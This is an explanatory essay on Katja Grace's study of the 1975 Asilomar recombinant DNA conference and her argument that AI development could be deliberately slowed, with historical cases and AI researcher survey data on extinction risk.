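# Katja Grace on the 1975 Asilomar conference and on slowing down AI

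## The Asilomar conference and how closely it resembles AI risk

Katja Grace studies how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop and what could go wrong with it. In 2015 she was a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. She co-founded the research organisation AI Impacts and leads its research team. Pillay (2024), writing in *TIME*, credited her surveys with giving outsiders some sense of how AI researchers think about the future.

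Two of Grace's texts discuss forgoing a valuable technology, or pursuing it more slowly, out of concern for safety or ethics. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) is her report for MIRI on a meeting in February 1975 at which biologists wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. People sometimes cite the meeting as a case of scientists foreseeing a technology's dangers and acting on them. MIRI wanted to check whether the basic story was true and what it might teach people who worry about AI. In her December 2022 post "Let's think about slowing down AI", Grace argues that people who fear AI had dismissed slowing it without good reason, and she counts recombinant DNA among the technologies that humanity has held back.

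### From Berg's experiment to the NIH guidelines

The story starts with an experiment that nobody finished. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his group were joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They meant to put the product back into *E. coli*. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course, where one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, told her it was about the most dangerous experiment anyone could do. Pollack then telephoned Berg to say the same. Berg's laboratory worked with K12, a strain that biologists generally believed could no longer live outside the lab, but microbiologists feared that it might still come into contact with the strain in people's intestines. Berg was annoyed and a little disbelieving. He asked around anyway, and dropped the experiment.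 (Grace dates the work to 1972; Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, has the objections arriving in mid-1971 and Berg giving way early the next year.)

At that point, making recombinant DNA still took rare skill and many enzymes. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an easier method from his work with Stanley Cohen at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a scientific meeting in New Hampshire. A single enzyme cut DNA to leave "sticky ends", where pieces from any two organisms could join. The combined DNA could be spliced into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and would then multiply along with the bacteria. Berg later told Grace that a high-school class could have done it.

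The participants became excited and alarmed on the same day, and by the next morning they had voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. A smaller majority had voted to publish the letter in *Science*. In the letter, the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, conceded that nobody had yet established any hazard and asked for a committee to investigate. According to Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg telephoned a few people himself, including David Baltimore, a biologist who later helped organise the conference. The group drafted its statement in a day of meetings.

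That statement, published in July 1974, called for the moratorium, and it is easy to overstate what it covered. In the body of her report Grace has the moratorium delaying three types of experiment. In an endnote she quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who counts two types postponed and a third that merely called for care. The text of the letter, which Baltimore reproduces, settles the matter in Krimsky's favour. Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off:

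- making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have (including new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics);
- linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

The third type of experiment was joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. The committee advised researchers to weigh such plans carefully but did not ask them to stop. All other experiments could continue. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory body, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Scientists kept to the moratorium, and Baltimore knows of no violation outside the Soviet Union.

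The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast that had hosted a smaller meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973. About 140 people came for three and a half days. Most were scientists, but lawyers, ethicists, officials and sixteen science reporters also attended, and the reporters agreed to publish nothing until it was over. The organisers ruled out discussion of biological weapons and of altering human genes. On the last night they drafted a statement, and the participants passed it with few votes against. It ended the moratorium and assigned each kind of experiment a level of containment. The greater the suspected risk, the stronger the laboratory's physical barriers had to be and the more thoroughly the host bacterium had to be disabled. A small class of experiments stayed off limits.

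In 1976 the NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines, which were binding for the scientists it funded and voluntary for industry. It has since revised them dozens of times, mostly to loosen them. Grace writes that by 2015 they placed few constraints on research, although her interviewees disagreed with each other about this. Berg told her that the general rules were gone and that the NIH's committee now mainly oversaw gene therapy. The Harvard geneticist George Church told her that every recombinant experiment still needed the committee's approval, but Baltimore's account is closer to Berg's.

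### Six features that make AI safety look unpromising

Grace worked from published sources, especially Krimsky's 1982 history *Genetic Alchemy*, and from four interviews. She spoke to Baltimore and Berg, who had organised the conference; Church, who had not attended but had worked in the field since about that time; and Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who talked about early responses to future risks in general. Endnotes, many of them long quotations, fill more than half of the report's 67 pages, so readers can check much of it. The judgments are harder to check because Grace calls them subjective, MIRI warned that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions, and the two organisers were recalling their own conference forty years later.

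It was Berger who supplied the test. Grace and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had talked with him about what made AI safety work look unpromising, and she drew six features from that conversation. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) gives the reasoning. AI safety efforts supposedly have all six features, and very few successful efforts of any kind have had them. If people have often tried such things and failed, that is a real ground for pessimism. If people have hardly ever tried, the lack of successes means little. So it is worth looking for past efforts with these features and seeing how they went. (A single success would show only that the features are not fatal. It could not give a success rate.)

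| Feature | What it means | Grace's verdict on Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The danger is unlike earlier problems | Fairly novel, though less so than AI |
| Low scientific concern | Leading scientists are not very worried | No: many were worried |
| Complex prediction | Harder to reason about than the basic physics of climate change | Yes, and about as speculative as AI risk |
| Narrow remedy | The response has little use if the danger is unreal | Mostly, except for better laboratory safety |
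| Little feedback | One attempt, without repeated correction | Apparently, but hard to compare with AI |
| Early action | Work begins fifteen or more years ahead | No: the danger was immediate |

The evidence on how novel the risks were is mixed. Recombinant organisms would be new, and the process that made them could combine genes that no natural route was thought to bring together, so the long history of mostly harmless natural microbes was a poor guide. But biologists had seen species invade new continents and knew that laboratory mutants tended to be feeble, and a new disease would still call for familiar measures such as gloves and quarantine. AI seemed stranger to Grace because people were anticipating things like total unemployment or government by non-humans, which no familiar policy deals with.

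The complexity of the prediction is easier to judge. Nobody could settle the risk by extrapolating from past accidents, so scientists relied on other arguments. Bernard Davis reasoned from natural selection that recombinant organisms would be at a disadvantage in the wild and so would not threaten the public. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, considered what might happen if genes for fixing nitrogen got into organisms that lack them. He thought the chance of catastrophe was extremely small, but it still worried him more than a few thousand extra cancer deaths. Judging such claims required expertise in virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, and most of the people judging them didn't have enough. Peterson quotes an interview in which Norman Zinder, who signed the 1974 letter, recalled that most early recombinant researchers had very little training in microbiology.

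The precautions varied in how useful they would have been if recombinant DNA had posed no danger. The moratorium would have had no obvious use, and it slowed promising research. The conference was slightly more useful because the organisers had included science in the programme, thinking that risks alone would bore people. Physical containment was useful either way, because many researchers were arriving from other fields without the basic habits of handling microbes. Grace found a similar mix in AI, where basic work on decision theory would be worth having anyway but methods for containing a dangerous system would not.

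Grace's verdict on feedback holds up least well. She reasons that nobody can recall a pathogen once it is out, and that biologists had no intermediate quantity to steer by, whereas carbon dioxide levels can be used to gauge the risk of a stalled ocean current. Those points are fair, but she defines the feature as a one-shot effort as opposed to an iterative process, and the remedy at Asilomar was iterative by design. Participants recommended frequent review and expected the precautions to relax as evidence came in, which is what happened. Although they could not risk learning from a catastrophe, they could learn from a long run of harmless experiments. It is much less clear that anyone could learn much about a more capable AI system from a long run of harmless ones.

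Asilomar plainly lacked the other two features. Krimsky wrote that the list of people behind the moratorium letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology", and three of the five conference organisers (Berg, Baltimore and Sydney Brenner) won Nobel Prizes. Equally prominent scientists dissented. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon changed his mind, and he voted against the organisers' statement along with Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Still, leaders of the field led the effort, whereas Grace noted that in 2015 AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk.

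Grace looked hard for evidence that participants worried about long-term risks and found almost none. Baltimore told her that they spent little time on dangers five or more years off because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered talk of the distant future, but it was about benefits. All the safety categories seem to have applied to experiments that someone could already do, and most people expected the risk to shrink as they learned more. One working group looked about as far ahead as anyone did when it warned of military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

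Asilomar therefore does not refute the pessimist's view, since it lacked the two features that made AI safety look most unusual. In 2015 Grace wrote a companion study on a better match, the physicist Leo Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. In 1934, nobody had yet discovered fission and the bomb was eleven years away. Other scientists took little interest for at least five years. AI Impacts rates the patent a reasonably good example and lists it with three other nuclear cases, but does not list Asilomar.

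### The comparison in 2026

Both mismatches have narrowed since 2015, and the change is all on the AI side.

Grace has kept the longest record of scientists' concern about AI, surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published answers are from October 2023, and in October 2025 she said the 2024 results were coming soon. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading venues. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

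Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. The simplest asked for the probability of future AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also reports. About 47% of them put the chance at 10% or more. That share was 51% among the 661 people whose question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and 41% among the 655 whose question set a limit of a hundred years.

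Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the headlines that followed, which reported that researchers thought there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% is a median, meaning that half the respondents gave 5% or more. It is not a measurement of the danger, and the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Another complaint is that worried people may have been more likely to take part. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replied that the invitation obscured the topic, that the team paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. This makes a large skew unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one. As an example of what self-selection can do, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% to a slightly altered version of the same question.

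The surveys show no surge of fear among AI researchers. Since 2016 they have also answered a broader question about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. So a fair number of AI researchers were probably already uneasy in 2015, when Grace wrote that few of them led on the issue, and the difference from Asilomar lay partly in who was willing to act. Opinion about what to do has changed more, with the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rising from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

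In the same 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current rate, 27% the current rate and 39% faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Frontier development is narrower than global progress, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.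 This looks much more like the Berg letter than anything Grace had to work with in 2015, though Berg and his colleagues were putting off the kind of experiments they did themselves, while the 2026 signatories are asking for the means to slow down later.

The gap in timing closed later. In the 2016 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would be feasible by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which also gave a 10% chance by 2027. The 2047 date was still 24 years away, beyond Grace's fifteen-year threshold, but the warnings of 2026 fall within it. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin wrote in September that a series of incidents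 and warnings had pushed the "once-abstract risk" of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who took part in the 2015 conversation with Berger, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

AI now has many worried insiders who think the danger is close, which makes Asilomar a better precedent than it was when Grace studied it. This doesn't answer Berger's original doubt, which was about people who start fifteen years early with little support from the experts. The people who were working on AI safety in 2015 may turn out to be the best test of that doubt.

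## Whether Asilomar worked and why scientists complied

Whether Asilomar worked depends on what counts as working. Grace asks whether the scientists predicted correctly, whether they predicted reasonably given what they knew, and whether they got the short-term results they wanted. She also asks whether they averted a disaster, and whether they would have if the danger had been real.

The hazards they feared turned out to be close to non-existent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. He told Grace that his committee's members had thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none could say the risk was zero. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove they were wrong to take precautions against a small chance of one. Still, as Grace points out, the people who thought the risk was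 even smaller made better predictions.

Scientists disagree about whether the committee should have known better. Berg says many of his colleagues think so, because biologists now know that microbes take up foreign DNA all the time. He thinks the committee overestimated the risk, but that caution was sensible because it had no data. Grace gives little weight to hindsight, because today's scientists have more facts than their colleagues of 1975 but probably don't reason any better. She tentatively sides with the majority at the time, who thought the concern worth acting on, though their view is weak evidence because many of them knew little microbiology.

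The short-term results were good. The moratorium held, the conference agreed on recommendations, the NIH adopted them, and microbiologists bred the disabled bacteria that the conference had called for. Grace warns that she picked these actions afterwards for being important, so their success is not very surprising. The bacteria were also less disabled than people believed. The easiest way to disable them was to delete a gene they needed to make some nutrient, so that they would starve outside the laboratory. Church and his colleagues later showed that such strains can survive beside wild *E. coli* that have burst and released the missing nutrient.

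There was no disaster to avert, so Asilomar cannot show that meetings of this kind prevent disasters. It leaves open what would have happened if the danger had been real.

### Two hypothetical cases

In Grace's first case, everything looks to the scientists as it did in 1975 and they take the same precautions, but the research is at the dangerous end of what they thought possible. She thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat, but may not have been enough. In her example, organisms escape about once a month, and elaborate precautions halve the chance. If the organism gives people a brief stomach ache, there are half as many stomach aches. If it destroys civilisation, only the first escape matters, and the precautions extend the average wait for it from one month to two.

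The example depends heavily on the starting rate. At one escape a month, precautions would have to cut the rate 1,200-fold to raise the average wait to a century. But if escapes were already so rare that one was unlikely within a century, halving the rate would be well worthwhile, because it would roughly halve the chance of disaster over that time. Grace suggests finding out how often harmless organisms escaped after Asilomar, but she left that outside her project, so she can't say whether the precautions would have made a substantial difference.

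In the second case, the danger is great and also looks much worse to the scientists. They could have moved many experiments up a containment level, or into the small class that nobody was to do, but they could not easily have devised stricter containment than the strictest they already had.

Grace doubts that the scientists would have stopped the field indefinitely. Putting off a few experiments is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a whole technology, so success at the first is little evidence that the second would succeed. The scientists also wanted to get on with their work and keep regulators away from it, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever constrain science. Grace doesn't think it obvious that concern for the public would have outweighed these motives if the danger had seemed serious but the evidence had been weak.

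Baltimore's account of drafting the 1974 letter supports her. He recalled that the committee was lenient about experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids because the arguments were vaguer, and because being strict would have made it harder to win support for the whole statement. So the committee was already limiting its request to what colleagues would accept, even though it was asking only for a short delay. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan thinks that if the later guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible, more scientists would have broken them.

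### Pressure, money and fear

The moratorium had no legal force, and Grace takes its success as evidence that informal pressure among scientists can achieve a good deal, at least for a while. Funders also backed the guidelines. Baltimore told her that the NIH provided more than 90% of research funding, and two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its lead. Almost any biologist who ignored the rules therefore risked losing their laboratory's funding.

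At the conference, fear of the law seems to have mattered a lot. On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who might be liable if recombinant DNA hurt someone, and raised the prospect of inspectors from the Department of Labor. Berg recalled that some of the scientists "blanched", and he believes the evening changed the outcome. Robert Sinsheimer, another participant, was disturbed that colleagues seemed to worry more about lawsuits than about giving somebody cancer. Brenner kept warning that the government would step in if the meeting did nothing. The scientists preferred rules they had written themselves and could loosen later.

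Critics expected companies to ignore the guidelines, which did not bind them. According to Berg, companies followed them more closely than almost any university did. Communities around their plants could have picketed them, and the companies could afford secure facilities. But they had less to give up, since most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technology for the first five or ten years.

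Grace describes commercial involvement as low at first. That is true of companies, but Stanford already had commercial ambitions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. The named inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Berg knew about the application, but most people in the field did not. The filing broke no rule, because the moratorium covered only experiments, but it meant that Stanford was preparing to license the technology while some of its scientists were asking everyone else to go slowly.

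Berg came to believe that money was also why the idea of a legal ban was dropped. He said Congress was considering tough laws until Boyer's company Genentech, founded in 1976, and its first share issue made the worry disappear. Cook-Deegan gives other reasons: scientists increasingly agreed that the risk of accidents was low, the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits, the NIH added non-scientists to its advisory committee, and researchers lobbied hard. Berg concluded in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should settle regulation with the public early. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he wrote, "it will simply be too late". The astronomer Martin Rees had argued in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in 1975, because the field was much larger and commercial pressure had made it more competitive.

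By Berg's standard, AI in 2026 is well past the deadline. Companies build the most capable systems and pay for the work themselves, so no single funder could do what the NIH did. They also have far more to lose from restraint than the companies of 1975, which were latecomers to their field rather than leaders. Rees's remark about size is harder to apply, because AI research is enormous but the most advanced work takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it. A few companies might agree more easily than thousands of laboratories, if competition allowed it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently did not want to count on that, since they asked the US government for help.

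### How far everyone complied

Grace writes that scientists universally observed the moratorium, citing articles by Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer. The phrase "universally observed" also appears in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, but this is not independent evidence if it comes from the same people. The organisers had good reason to remember their moratorium as a success, and they had no enforcement system to detect violations.

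Cook-Deegan is a better witness because he was not an organiser. He looked for violations of research moratoria and reported that none were known from the voluntary phase. Nobody seems to have documented a breach, though Baltimore made an exception for the Soviet Union. The halt was also short and narrow.

The NIH guidelines lasted much longer, and Cook-Deegan counts two known breaches of them. The first took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a convenient new plasmid, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it, which he didn't do until July. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval by telephone and used the plasmid to clone the rat gene for insulin. His colleague Peter Seeburg used it to clone the gene for rat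 growth hormone. Ullrich apparently didn't know that approval and certification were different.

The group's next actions are harder to excuse. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. But in Cook-Deegan's chronology, Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified. He confirmed on 2 March that he had the gene, and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The group then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe than the first, and announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* broke the story at the end of September. In a patent case that was under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote, a federal judge later doubted that the official investigations had brought out all the facts.

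Congress was debating legislation that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to a stricter law. Fear of outside control had encouraged scientists to write rules, so they also had a reason to keep quiet about breaking them.

The second breach was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a hereditary blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told both patients he would not use it. His university's review board had not yet ruled on his proposal, and rejected it the day after he finished. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. A third case, at Harvard, turned out to be confusion over paperwork.

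Cook-Deegan still considers the guidelines a remarkable success, while Yi cites the UCSF affair as a sign that nobody was effectively regulating the race to clone genes. Two breaches in four years is not many, but the public learned of both from journalists, and nobody knows how many others went unreported. That uncertainty matters most for the claim that industry always complied. An environmental group discovered the gap in Harvard's paperwork by requesting NIH files, but companies that took no NIH money had no such paperwork to file.

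### Who got to decide

Grace also lists flaws in how the scientists reached their decisions. Berg noticed that they readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, whose telephone call had stopped Berg's experiment, said a "shade" comes over your eyes when a problem affects your own work. He admitted he would probably have found a rationalisation too if he had needed the technique.

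A small group also kept control of the result. The organisers meant to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, and held one only when Brenner, a fellow organiser, asked for a show of hands. They won easily but kept editing the draft afterwards, and Sinsheimer complained that the final report differed in several significant respects from the version people had voted on. They also refused to publish the plasmid working group's full report because they feared it would look like a minority report.

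The organisers also kept the invitations narrow. Yi reports that a working-group chair consulted Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, about risks. Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research, and was not invited. Berg and Baltimore argued that the narrow agenda made agreement possible, and pointed to later meetings on stem cells, where people argued about religion and ethics and settled nothing. This defence is reasonable, but the agenda also excluded biological weapons, the danger that proved most real. Three of the Soviet scientists at Asilomar hid their links to their country's biological weapons work, as the South Seattle Emerald reported in *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), and the Soviet Union later used recombinant DNA in weapons research. A frank discussion of weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped a secret state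 programme, but it might have kept people from treating laboratory accidents as the whole problem.

Historians returned to these exclusions around the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the conference's legacy as its model of scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, called the conference "an inherently political event", meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. On her account, the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. An anniversary meeting took up a more practical weakness. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* explains that the 1975 approach equated safety with physical containment, which doesn't work for organisms intended for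 release.

Blue and Hogan extend the political criticism to AI in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They argue that the Asilomar model lets the people who develop a technology define what is wrong with it, and leaves the public and regulators to react. They see the same fault in the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary principles that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, produced at an invitation-only meeting at the same site in 2017. Peterson describes a similar dispute in the early 1970s, before the conference, between radical scientists who wanted the public to help decide which research went ahead and reformists who wanted scientists to take the lead.

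The charge that scientists were trying to avoid public control is well supported, partly by their own words. In 1976 Singer wrote that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", and Boyer later called the exercise self-serving. They didn't succeed everywhere. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban and set up a review board with a majority of non-scientists. Whether self-regulation did harm is a separate question. Cook-Deegan thinks a rigid law would have been a serious error, because the research proved so useful and the hazards so slight. That judgement depends on how things turned out, and would look very different in either of Grace's hypothetical cases.

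People worried about AI mostly cite Grace's report as background on the conference, and hardly anyone has published criticism of it. As Grace says, it could add only one case. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015), law professor Hank Greely looked for other fields in which scientists had called a halt until they could meet and sort out the issues. He found only a couple of examples, too few to tell whether the process works.

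## Whether valuable technologies have been deliberately held back

Grace's 2022 post lists more precedents than Greely found, because she doesn't require that scientists themselves initiated the halt. She includes any valuable technology that people seem to have pursued much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics.

### A modest thesis and a broad definition

People who fear that someone will build an AI that takes over the world can try to build a safe one first or try to keep anyone from building the dangerous one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace complains that the people around her had put enormous effort into building a safe AI and dismissed prevention almost without discussion.

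Grace has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but she thinks the first guess should be a strong "probably", and that people should think a decent amount before they write off such a large group of options. She is most bothered that researchers met the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people want) with enthusiasm, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject.

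Grace counts any of three things as slowing AI: less AI progress overall, for example because funding falls; a shift of people and money from riskier work to other work; or a halt to some kinds of work until people can be very confident that the work is safe. The halt might be permanent for some systems.

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought Grace used "slowing down AI" to cover too many different things. He replied the next day in a comment on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), which shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cutting investment in computing power, moving researchers to safety work, agreeing on best practices and raising the alarm seemed to him quite different activities, and many were already happening. He preferred to reserve the phrase for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems. He agreed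 that few people worked on that, but said many of Grace's arguments were really defences of AI policy in general.

Another reader, Seo Sanghyeon, asked whether holding back deployment would cut funding and so slow capabilities too. Brundage answered that progress had depended heavily on cheaper computing, which owed more to video games and ordinary improvements in chips than to the most powerful AI systems. He expected this might change, and it has, now that the leading companies sell their most capable public models.

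In most of Grace's examples, somebody restricted the use of a technology or delayed one kind of experiment. Brundage's complaint matters for the historical argument because these are not slowdowns in his sense. Examples of a whole field deliberately slowing its own progress are much harder to find.

### The argument from history

Many people assume that a technology which is possible and profitable will arrive whatever anyone does. Grace's argument against this comes to four steps:

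1. Some technologies had large economic value.
2. People slowed or avoided them out of concern for safety or ethics.
3. So economic pressure does not make a technology inevitable.
4. So people could slow AI.

One sound example is enough to reach the third step, but the fourth requires examples that resemble AI. Most of the dispute is about whether the examples do.

Grace relates the assumption to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, unless technological effort effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Her examples count against the cruder belief that nobody can affect when technologies arrive, but they can't refute Bostrom's conjecture, because it sets no date.

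Her list includes trials of strep A vaccines, nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, genetic manipulation of humans, geoengineering, recreational drugs and much research on human subjects. It also includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, though she wonders whether these "just aren't useful". She presents the list as guesswork and says that the language model GPT-3, among other sources, partly inspired it.

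The entries vary considerably in quality. Grace writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while 500,000 people a year died of the disease worldwide. If so, the delay was long and had a clear legal cause. But nobody knows how soon trials would have produced a working vaccine, so the number of deaths caused by the ban is unknown. An American ban also doesn't explain why other countries failed to produce a vaccine.

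Human genetic manipulation is a clearer example of restraint than of a valuable technology. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue it, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. China imprisoned a scientist who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce babies with altered genes. But Grace does not estimate how much countries are giving up, and governments have little incentive to pursue a benefit that might arrive a generation later.

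Grace gives recombinant DNA one line, which mentions the moratorium and the guidelines that followed. Her 2015 findings make it a poor example of a technology that is "drastically slower than it could be", because the moratorium was narrow and ended after about seven months, and the guidelines soon loosened. Asilomar fits better in her list of ways to slow AI, where she suggests that researchers and companies could work out in advance which precautions to take in well-defined future situations, "Asilomar Conference style". The biologists did roughly that, and it didn't require them to give up anything valuable for long.

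Grace also cites penicillin as evidence that economic forces are weak. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. If small obstacles could delay something so valuable for a decade, she argues, deliberate opposition should be able to do more.

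### Three cases in detail

AI Impacts followed up the list with case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. By late 2023 Heninger had investigated three, which *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises roughly as follows.

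| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments | 1974, when it was proposed |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, in some countries | Local protests, accidents and political decisions | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
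| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for covid-19 | Ethical review boards | 1974, when US law created the boards |

**Geoengineering** here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. Before 2006, a taboo limited scientific journals to one or two papers on the subject a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published one in 2006, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. At the time of the study, researchers had attempted two outdoor experiments since 2010. Neither went ahead, because most climate scientists were opposed, funders followed their lead, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal.

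The trillions of dollars in benefits from geoengineering would be spread across the world, so they overstate how tempted any one actor would be to use it. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, that a coastal city would do as well or better by building dikes, and that an oil company would gain little. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, adds that nobody needs geoengineering yet, since it works within months or years and the costs of warming are still fairly low. The lack of research still needs explaining. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but they also block the experiments that might show it.

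At least one person has broken the restraint. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how the founder of a startup called Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022. Cooling the planet would cost billions a year, so a few balloons don't change the overall pattern. But if one small company could deploy a technology in full, it could end the restraint on its own.

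**Nuclear power** is the best documented of the three, partly because countries made different choices. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy voted against it after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to phase it out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The US federal government never banned it, but safety rules grew stricter and kept changing, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

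Heninger's nuclear study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the American loss by assuming that a fifth of US electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, switched from coal to nuclear power, and that nuclear power cost $20 less per megawatt-hour under better rules. The switch would save $16 billion a year and, at 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours from coal, prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year.

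Both figures depend on coal being the alternative. Against natural gas, the direct saving almost vanishes and the deaths fall to about 2,000. By Heninger's own numbers, coal's share of US electricity fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022 while gas rose to 40%, so gas is becoming the fairer comparison. The estimate also assumes that different rules would have made reactors cheap. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, blame construction delays, cost overruns, safety and waste for repeatedly disappointing American hopes for nuclear power. Regulation caused some of those delays, but Heninger doesn't establish how many. He also isn't sure whether activists meant the rules to stop construction or whether the regulator had no reason to care.

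The German figures are firmer. Heninger cites a study which found that closing half the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth $0.2 billion.

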